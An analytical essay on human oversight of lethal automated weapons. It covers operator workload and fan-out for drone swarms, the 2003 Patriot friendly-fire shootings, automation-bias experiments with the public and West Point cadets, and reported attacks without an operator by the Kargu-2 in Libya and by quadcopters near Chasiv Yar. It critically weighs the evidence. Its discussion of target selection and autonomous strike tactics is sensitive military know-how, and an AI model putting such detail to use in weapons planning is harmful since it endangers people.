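Experiments since OFFSET ended have looked at narrower questions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how an operator's workload changes when a swarm grows or shrinks, as it would when reinforcements arrive or drones are shot down. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the effort.

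When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to find the task as hard as before, or harder than when the number had stayed the same. When it rose slightly, they found the task no harder, and sometimes easier. These effects on effort faded when the number changed by eight, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions. A commander whose swarm doubles during an attack may therefore miss more. However, the participants only watched the drones, and Hunt and colleagues expect that in practice software will do most of the watching while the operator assigns tasks and deals with new problems.

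In combat the groups have been much smaller. RUSI thinks "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better than "swarm", and finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal in September 2025 that his unit usually flew three drones together using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, and had flown as many as eight. One drone scouted and the other two carried bombs. The drones automatically coordinated when to strike and which would drop its bomb first, but a person authorised the use of force.

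That mission had a crew of three: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, the same job would have taken nine people, but there was still one person for every drone. Swarmer claims that it has tested groups of 25 and that Ukrainian forces have used its software more than 100 times, but the number of uses does not show how often the drones chose well. China's Atlas swarm is known from a demonstration, which can show that many drones fly together but not how many strikes an operator could judge under fire.

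RUSI says one person can control 100 drones today. It also describes one operator using a planning app to send tens of fixed-wing drones on long-range strikes. Both are consistent with Swarmer's small groups. If planners settle every target before launch, the operator may have little to decide in flight. One person can supervise fewer drones when the drones find new targets and submit them for approval.

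### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can adequately supervise "fan-out". A common estimate is

FO = NT/IT + 1

where NT (neglect time) is how long a drone can be left alone and IT (interaction time) is how long the operator needs to deal with it once. Suppose a drone can fly for 300 seconds without help and each interaction takes 20 seconds. While the operator leaves the first drone alone, she has time for 300/20 = 15 others. Adding the first drone gives 16.

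Suppose ten drones reach the target area together and ask for approval in the same minute. The operator can give only three of them a full 20-second review in that time. If she divides the minute equally, each gets six seconds. If she takes 20 seconds for each, the last drone waits three minutes before she looks at its picture, and in that time a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves two and a half kilometres.

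The formula misses this because it assumes that the drones take turns asking for help, which they would not do even without a coordinated attack. If each of the 16 drones asks for help once, at a random moment, in every cycle of 320 seconds, the operator will get an average of three requests a minute, but more than three in about 35 per cent of minutes. Requests will bunch together much more when the drones attack together, because commanders often want them to arrive at once to saturate the defences.

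It also leaves the operator no spare time. With 16 drones, she is busy for all 320 seconds of each cycle, so any delay makes the next drone wait. She needs time to recall where each drone is and what she last told it, and someone may be talking to her on the radio, which both OFFSET commanders said added to their load. Small changes in the invented figures make a large difference:

| Assumption | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
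|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 seconds | 20 seconds | 16 |
| Ten more seconds to switch between drones | 300 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 |
| Drones need attention every minute | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 |
| Each target takes two minutes to judge | 300 seconds | 120 seconds | 3.5 |

Hunt and colleagues note that fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that no single number would be practical. A manufacturer's claim that one person can control 100 drones therefore means little unless the manufacturer also says what that person has to decide. The formula also doesn't measure the quality of each decision. An operator may be able to confirm a radar in an empty field in twenty seconds but need far longer to find out who is in a nearby house.

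### Ways to reduce the load

An operator can approve a group of targets in one decision. If the ten drones have found vehicles in three formations, the operator can review them all in three 20-second checks. This is reasonable if the operator has good grounds to treat the vehicles alike, such as when a surveillance drone has followed the same missile battery for an hour. The case for group approval is much weaker if software has grouped the vehicles because they look similar. The operator has only five or six seconds per vehicle and may mistake an ambulance in the middle of a column for another lorry. One mistaken approval would also release several attacks instead of one.

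The supervisor has to approve attacks on particular vehicles, such as "the six launchers in this field", and the drones can then decide which drone attacks which launcher. Approving "any launcher in this district" would leave the drones to select the targets. Even a particular group can change between approval and attack, so the approval should lapse after a short time or when another vehicle joins the group.

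Limits on area and time reduce how many objects the drones can find and let staff study the place before the launch. In an hour, staff can establish where the houses around a single road junction are and when the market opens, which nobody could do during a 20-second review. But requests can still arrive together, and to prevent that, a commander has to send fewer armed drones at a time. Three drones in the air can't produce ten requests at once, though they are also much less likely to saturate an air defence.

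Adding operators gives each target more time. Four people could handle the ten requests in a minute if the requests were spread fairly evenly. If all ten needed an answer within 20 seconds, the swarm would need ten people, as many as ten individually piloted drones. Operators also have to coordinate. When OFFSET's two commanders divided the town between them on 18 November, one said this lowered the workload. The other found the work harder because of the talk in the room and the effort of working out which commander had caused something near the boundary.

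Software can limit what reaches the operator. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine's experience, recommends a cap on priority alerts per person, queues sorted by urgency, and a confidence score with every recommendation. The first two would help, but they would let some targets escape. The scores may not help, since Adams and colleagues warn that weighing the software's confidence could add to the commander's work.

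The fate of requests that nobody reaches matters more than any of these measures. If the drones need approval to attack, the seven targets that the operator has no time to review escape. Under supervision, the drones attack those targets anyway, so a designer who switches from approval to supervision to cope with the volume clears the queue by giving up human review.

Letting drones attack without a person approving each target can be acceptable in air defence. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that destroys incoming drones without individual approval, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. An incoming drone has nobody aboard, and a late decision may kill people on the ground. The argument is weaker when crewed aircraft are in the same airspace, and it does not apply to an attack on vehicles in a town.

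### When approval becomes nominal

Approval is nominal when it no longer depends on what the operator sees, even if she still presses a button for every target. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian program that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief asks when exhausted staff begin to "rubber-stamp" them.

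At 20 seconds each, 12,000 weekly reviews would take about 67 hours, which two people could manage in a working week. At ten minutes each, they would take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 people. Whether the validation is real therefore depends on how many people do it, how long each target needs and how many arrive at once, none of which the article gives. It also depends on how many of the identified assets anyone proposes to attack.

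The Cipher Brief suggests treating an approval rate near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. This is sensible, but a high rate doesn't prove that operators are approving requests without checking them, because very accurate software would also produce one. A commander could learn more by adding known false targets to the queue during training and counting how many the operators refuse. If they refuse most of them at one request per minute but hardly any at ten, approval stops working as a check for that crew somewhere between those rates. The same test would also reveal automation bias.

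Even with five minutes to decide, an operator can't know whether a bus has just pulled up beside the target if her picture is half a minute old, as some of OFFSET's position reports were. She also needs to be able to refuse without justifying each refusal to an impatient superior. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical ability to interrupt or disagree. Blame for a mistake then tends to fall on the person nearest the system, even if commanders gave her ten targets and one minute to judge them.

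## Human oversight that failed in the Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to judge a single target. They mistook a British Tornado returning from Iraq for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. People had the authority to stop both attacks.

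Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defences, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot (human approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (human supervision). During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

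### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shooting is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in the early hours, at about 18,000 feet, when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

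The battery queried the track using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded signal which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, and the crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A power failure might have disabled both modes on the Tornado, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

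The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

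US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American news story. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes.

### The F/A-18

Accounts of the second shooting disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of its investigation. White's aircraft was one of two F/A-18s near Karbala that were returning to their carrier. One battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery.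 Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

Hawley describes a different order. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but a launcher on "ready" in automatic mode needs no further order to fire, and the first one available did.

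According to the Post, people approved an attack because they had false information. According to Hawley, nobody approved it, and the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Hawley led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, so he was well placed to know, but he wrote his personal account 14 years after the shooting. The two versions may describe the same order, if Central Command summarised "bring your launchers to ready" as an order to launch.

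The cause of the false track is also uncertain. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can create a "ghost" missile. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had spent part of the war with a Patriot battery, also found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot screens as incoming missiles. If Postol's guess is right, both batteries' reports came from the same interaction between radars, so the second did not independently confirm the first and added very little evidence. The operators still had good reason to feel surer when the second battery agreed.

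An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Where the failures lay

| | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Missile criteria broad enough to fit a descending aircraft | A false missile track, probably from radar interference |
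| Identification equipment | Faulty transponder on the aircraft; no Mode 1 codes in the battery | No specific fault in the public accounts |
| Information | Battery cut off from the wider air picture | Two batteries and a command centre reinforced one error |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Director did not know, or did not remember, what "ready" would do |
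| Procedure | Return route took no account of Patriot positions; loose rules for self-defence | Launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode |

Some of these failures were well known before the war. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered missiles used worldwide. The British inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

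### Why the authority to refuse added so little

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no image of the aircraft and relied on a screen that showed little except the software's conclusion. Their main check was IFF, but the software already used a lack of response as one sign of a missile, so the check repeated part of the software's test. To oversee such a system effectively, an operator needs evidence that the software has not already used, such as a report from another kind of sensor or a call to someone who knows which aircraft are due back.

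The crews had also trained for heavy missile attacks, so they had reason to expect that an alarm would be real. But the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If, hypothetically, the software had recognised every missile and mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An alarm would then have been as likely to be false as true. Of Patriot's 11 engagements during the war, two hit friendly aircraft.

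A minute is three times as long as the 20-second reviews in the earlier drone example, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait believed a missile was about to hit them. If they were right, waiting might have killed them. They could have used the minute better if they had been able to ask the battalion directly about returning aircraft. Without that information, extra time would have helped mainly because the aircraft's flight path would have changed.

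Much of the crews' trust in the system came from the Army. Hawley traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed that position after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against the change in 1992, but by his account the warning had no effect.

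Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. Accepting a recommendation without checking it may be a personal failing, but an operator whose instructors taught her to trust the system is doing her job. In that case, the people who write the training and procedures are the ones who must fix the problem.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked after the shootings how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who mostly watch automatic engagements also get little practice at judging doubtful tracks, which makes that skill hard to maintain. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of it to begin with, because their training had not concentrated on false alarms. Even a skilled operator would have had few ways to use her judgement, since Patriot's automatic mode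 was mostly all or nothing. She could stop an engagement but had little influence over how the software reached it.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Two shootings are too few to show how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, without a clear view of the whole aircraft.

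After participants gave their first answer, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, which they could accept or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

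Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their "AI background", a score combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with higher scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

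The curve measures reliance on AI, which is useful when it leads a participant to change a wrong answer to a right one. Many had good reason to want help, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of five and guessing would give 2.5. The rates at which people changed their answers also don't show by themselves that those at the bottom of the scale were too wary, since those at the top changed theirs even less. Accuracy is better evidence that knowledge helped. Among the participants least confident in their own ability, it rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve is less certain than the middle.

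A survey task cannot reproduce the work of a trained crew. Participants had not sat through an uneventful night shift, had no commander waiting for their answer, and were in no danger if they hesitated. They also looked at the aircraft and answered before receiving any advice, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the software's label first and never saw the aircraft. The survey may therefore understate how much a Patriot operator would rely on the software, although training could make an operator either more or less sceptical than the public.

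### The same task with West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

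| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed incorrect AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed incorrect AI advice when they received it, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, but they still followed it about one time in 12. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, but it cannot show that military education caused the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more widely used, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

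The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate distrust of the AI. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those came with AI advice, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analyse 516, so they seem to include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the cadet had already answered correctly. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

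Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent otherwise. The description made almost no difference in the matched public sample. The cadets' response is encouraging if such descriptions are accurate for the conditions in which people use the system. The Patriot crews had also been told to trust their system, but its testing had not prepared it for skies full of friendly aircraft.

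The task also left out some mistakes that matter in air defence. Participants had no chance to notice a threat that the AI had missed, or to become complacent after watching it succeed for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good record can therefore make a rare mistake harder to catch. To test this, researchers would need experienced air-defence crews and much longer sessions.

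### More automation or better oversight

The 2003 shootings could support improving the software and giving the crew less to do. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Hawley criticizes the automatic mode but accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for an operator to control each step. Tighter criteria for classifying a target as a missile would probably have saved the Tornado, whatever the Patriot crew believed. People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

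The Defense Science Board instead recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Simply removing the Patriot crew would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already classified it as a missile and the aircraft's transponder was not responding. A slower decision probably would have saved it. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the order was only to prepare, and the system attacked because it was in automatic mode.

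For aircraft, the evidence from 2003 favours better oversight. The fixes that would have helped most were better information, tighter criteria and a little more time, all of which a crew can use. The case for automation is stronger for ballistic missiles, because waiting can leave no time to intercept. If an army let Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles but required approval for everything else, it would need a second, independent source to confirm that the target was a missile. Without that check, the rule would have allowed the attack on the F/A-18, which the software mistook for a ballistic missile.

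Slower use is also risky, because a crew that waits for a second source may lose its radar to a real anti-radiation missile. Armies also want to make decisions faster and with fewer staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven, a targeting program, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 supporting it in the 2003 invasion. That leaves far fewer people to notice an error.

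### Evidence that could settle the question

Patriot's record since 2003 is not enough to separate the effects of automation from those of oversight. The U.S. Army (2004) said it had changed hardware, software and tactics, and added satellite radios to give battalion command centres a better picture. Because it made these changes together, a lower accident rate would not show which one had worked. Friendly-fire shootings have not ended. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

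Battery logs from 2003 would be better evidence of how well human oversight worked than the shootings are. The shootings are public because they killed people, whereas a crew that correctly ignored a false alarm would have attracted little attention. If crews dismissed dozens of false missile tracks, removing their oversight would have led to more aircraft being shot down. If they fired whenever the rules allowed, their approval was little more than a formality.

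Researchers could test the alternatives in a simulator by replaying the same recorded tracks, including real missiles and friendly aircraft with silent transponders, to trained crews near the end of long, quiet shifts. Some crews would use the 2003 display and training. Others would get a wider air picture, an extra 30 seconds to decide, or practice with false alarms, first separately and then together. The researchers would also run software with tighter criteria on the same tracks, without a crew. They would need to count both the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles that got through, because a crew could spare every friendly aircraft by never firing. If the software did at least as well as the best-prepared crews on both measures, the case for more automation would be strong. If those crews spared more friendly aircraft without letting more missiles through, armies would have good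 reason to keep a person in the decision and pay for the information and training that person needs.

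## Reported attacks without an operator in Libya and at Chasiv Yar

The Patriot crews of 2003 could have stopped both attacks but lacked the information they needed. In two later cases, drones may have attacked people when nobody could have stopped them. A 2021 United Nations report describes weapons in Libya that could attack without a link to an operator. In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone maker said that ten quadcopters had attacked without one near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine.

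### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, drove the forces of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written for the UN Security Council, describes their retreat in a short history of the war, mainly to explain how breaches of the arms embargo had changed the fighting. The Panel writes that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition, hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It says these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability.

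The word "find" implies that the weapon has to pick out its target, unlike a fire-and-forget missile. The Panel therefore claims that these weapons could select targets, but it doesn't say that any of them did so in an attack. A drone that can work without a link may also work with one, and the Panel writes that the convoys were "remotely engaged", which fits an attack with an operator at least as well as one without. Because of the "or", a reader also can't tell which kind of weapon struck any particular convoy.

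In the passage, the Panel does not attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" it reports were among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which came under combined attack from armed drones and autonomous weapons. Attacks on convoys probably killed people, and a Kargu-2 may have killed some of them.

The Panel's report gives far more detail about a drone strike on a military academy in January 2020 than about the Kargu-2. Its annexes list each of the 26 dead students and include a committee's identification of the missile from its fragments. The firmest finding about the Kargu-2 is an entry in a table of embargo violations, which names Turkey as responsible for the transfer and gives 27 May 2020 as the date the Panel identified it. This is good evidence that the weapon reached Libya. The account of its use has weaker support, because the Panel gives only one list of sources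 for the whole history. That list includes confidential military sources, published articles and social media commentary, and readers cannot tell which of them supports the sentence about data links.

The passage later became known as the record of the first killing by an autonomous weapon. That description is accurate only if a Kargu-2 attacked without an operator, the attack killed someone, and no autonomous weapon had killed before. The Panel did not state either of the first two, and the third depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. The Panel's table of weapons sent to the same side includes a Harpy, a radar-homing munition that counts as autonomous under the broad American definition and is much older than the Kargu-2.

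### The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The Ukrainian claim is much more specific. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom the news agency UNIAN identifies as chief executive of the drone manufacturer Aero Center. He spoke to New Scientist magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the magazine's article to 10 June 2026. The many later reports retell this interview, so they don't confirm the claim.

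Kokhanovskyy said that a Ukrainian unit ran the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a set stretch of the front, then searched for targets. The software setting was called "Terminator" mode. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". The operators had no video, and the drones would kill everything they saw. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. He gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

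If this is accurate, the attack was fully autonomous, because nobody chose the soldiers or the truck as targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, calls the ten drones a small swarm, but nothing in the accounts suggests that they coordinated.

Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that he was not present at the test. Somebody in the unit inspected the ground through a drone's camera, and he has not described how their conclusion reached him. UNIAN reports that the inspection found a couple of dead Russians, and that people inferred from this that the autonomous drones had killed them. That inference depends on how well the unit knew what was in the area before the test. Artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar, so the bodies may already have been there. The Ukrainian news site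 24tv.ua notes that nobody has published video of the attack or any other direct evidence of it.

The date of the test is also unclear. Mako puts it around mid-2024, while Glavnoe's account places it during counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. The test may have taken place during a local Ukrainian counterattack, or the year may be wrong.

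It seems likely that some test took place, though the details could have changed before they reached Kokhanovskyy. He sells drones, so he has a commercial reason to describe a successful test in battle. But he volunteered at an official event that a Ukrainian unit had done something the government says its forces do not do. He also claimed only one truck, and he would probably have claimed more if he were inventing the story to advertise. The government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to.

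Others repeated the claim with more certainty. Two days after the interview, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and it reported "a couple of soldiers" as two deaths. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Neither cites any evidence beyond the interview.

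### Fedorov's statements and the strikes on Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov has promoted drone autonomy more prominently than any other Ukrainian official. In July 2025, he acknowledged in RBC-Ukraine's interview *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. By June 2026, two years after the reported test, he was defence minister and still described cheap drones that "will search for targets and destroy them" as the "next step", according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*.

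On 1 July 2026 he discussed Ukraine's drone strikes on occupied Crimea in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffering one crisis after another*. He called the peninsula a Russian military base and pointed to fuel shortages there. His remarks are consistent with a campaign against fuel storage and equipment, but they don't show that software selected any of the targets or that Ukraine tested drones without operators in Crimea.

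Even the word "autonomous" would not be enough to show that an attack had no operator. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes interceptors that "autonomously" shoot down Russian drones, but according to Fedorov, the system guides itself only after an operator selects the target and gives the command.

An attack on fuel storage would also be a different test from the one Kokhanovskyy described. A fuel tank cannot surrender, and because it does not move, staff can study it for weeks and load its coordinates before launch. A drone that flies to those coordinates does not select its target, but one that searches an area for any fuel tank does, and it may choose the wrong one because a tank that supplies an army can look exactly like one that supplies a town. Missile launchers, like radars, are easier to distinguish from civilian objects,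 though attacks on any of these targets could still kill people nearby.

| Claim | Established | Asserted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | The weapon reached Libya | It could find and attack targets without a link | Whether one attacked without an operator, and whether it killed anyone |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | A drone maker described the test publicly | Ten drones searched alone and hit a couple of soldiers and a truck | The unit, the exact date, and what the drones attacked |
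| Crimea, 2026 | Ukrainian drones attacked the peninsula | The strikes caused fuel shortages | Whether software selected any target |

### Why such attacks are hard to verify

A soldier who sees a quadcopter dive at a lorry cannot tell from the dive who or what chose the target. The pilot may have picked out the lorry a few seconds earlier and lost the link on the way down. Planners may have stored the parked lorry's position before the launch, or the drone may have searched the area and settled on the lorry by itself.

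The first explanation is often the most likely, because many drones have terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing their signal, but still relied on people to tell targets apart.

The pilot's station can keep the video of an ordinary FPV attack even though the drone is destroyed. Without a link, the station receives nothing to record, and the explosion is likely to destroy any record on board. Mako warns that missing operator logs and video make violations of the law harder to verify and easier to deny. Wreckage provides only a little evidence. The Russian Molniya described in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) had no control antenna, so probably no pilot steered it by radio,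 but someone may have chosen its target before launch.

Radio receivers near the target could show that a drone was radio-silent throughout its flight. Investigators would then have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which carries a pilot's commands without a radio signal. The strongest evidence would be a radio-silent drone with no cable attacking a vehicle that arrived after launch. Nobody could have stored that vehicle's position in advance or directed the drone at it in flight, so the software must have selected it.

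The best evidence is in the attacker's own records of the software version, search area, target settings and launch order. For Chasiv Yar, investigators would need these records and footage of the same ground before and after the attack. The unit could also have fitted at least one drone with a transmitter that sent back video but accepted no commands. The video would have shown what the software did, although Russian receivers might have detected the signal. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the unit did not do this, which is odd for a test because the developers would have learned little about which objects the software had noticed and passed over.

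### What ten drones can show about effectiveness

UNIAN, summarising a report by the technology site Ars Technica, notes that nobody knows how well the quadcopters chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots. Their success rate is also uncertain. If the soldiers were in the truck, one drone could have caused all the reported damage. Or several drones could have attacked the same target, and the accounts don't cover what happened to the rest.

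Even if we generously assume that exactly three of the ten drones each hit a separate target, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval), because there were so few drones. This range holds only if the drones' results were independent, which they probably were not, since all ten ran the same software over the same ground.

Whether three hits is a good result also depends on how piloted drones would have done. It would be strong if Russian jamming stopped nine piloted drones out of ten, but poor if pilots usually hit with six out of ten. The unit had piloted drones, since it used some for the inspection, and could have sent ten into a similar area under the same jamming for comparison. However, it would have needed many more than ten of each to detect any but a very large difference.

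The test is even less informative about mistakes. Even if all ten drones had attacked only Russian soldiers and vehicles, the rate of mistaken attacks could still have been about one in four. Kokhanovskyy described the drones as destroying whatever they found. If he meant this literally, the software did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, or fighting soldiers from wounded or surrendering ones. The safety of everyone else then depended on the unit choosing a place and time when no one else was present.

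### Why the unit may not have repeated the test

Kokhanovskyy said "we never implemented it more widely". Most accounts take this to mean the test happened once, but it could also mean that a few units tried it and nobody adopted it. He might not know about later tests, and the public heard nothing about this one for two years.

According to 24tv.ua, the reason was Ukraine's rules, which in effect forbid AI from making the final decision to attack. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the press event spoke of talks with defence companies about relaxing those rules, so the rules do seem to constrain companies. But they are not a complete explanation. If they already applied when the first test took place, they did not prevent it, and if they came later, the test may have been one of the reasons for them.

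Another possibility is that the drones performed poorly. An academic quoted in Tom's Hardware concluded that the attack must have shown that keeping people involved works better. This is a guess based on the method not spreading, and an army can abandon an effective weapon for legal or political reasons. It is still reasonable, because Ukraine has adopted most of its successful drones quickly and in large numbers.

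The method may also have been too awkward to use often. UNIAN points out that a commander would have to plan carefully to keep the drones from killing friendly troops or civilians. Positions around Chasiv Yar changed hands and small groups moved at night, so ground that held only Russians in the morning might hold a Ukrainian patrol by the afternoon. Nobody could have recalled the drones if the patrol was late coming back.

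Terminal guidance offered units much of the benefit of a drone that searches alone, with less risk. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 3rd Army Corps, speaking only for his own unit, told reporters that its drones use terminal guidance but do not select and attack targets without an operator. Terminal guidance is enough when a drone loses its link only in the last seconds. The case for a drone that searches alone is stronger where jamming cuts the link before the pilot can see a target.

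## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026

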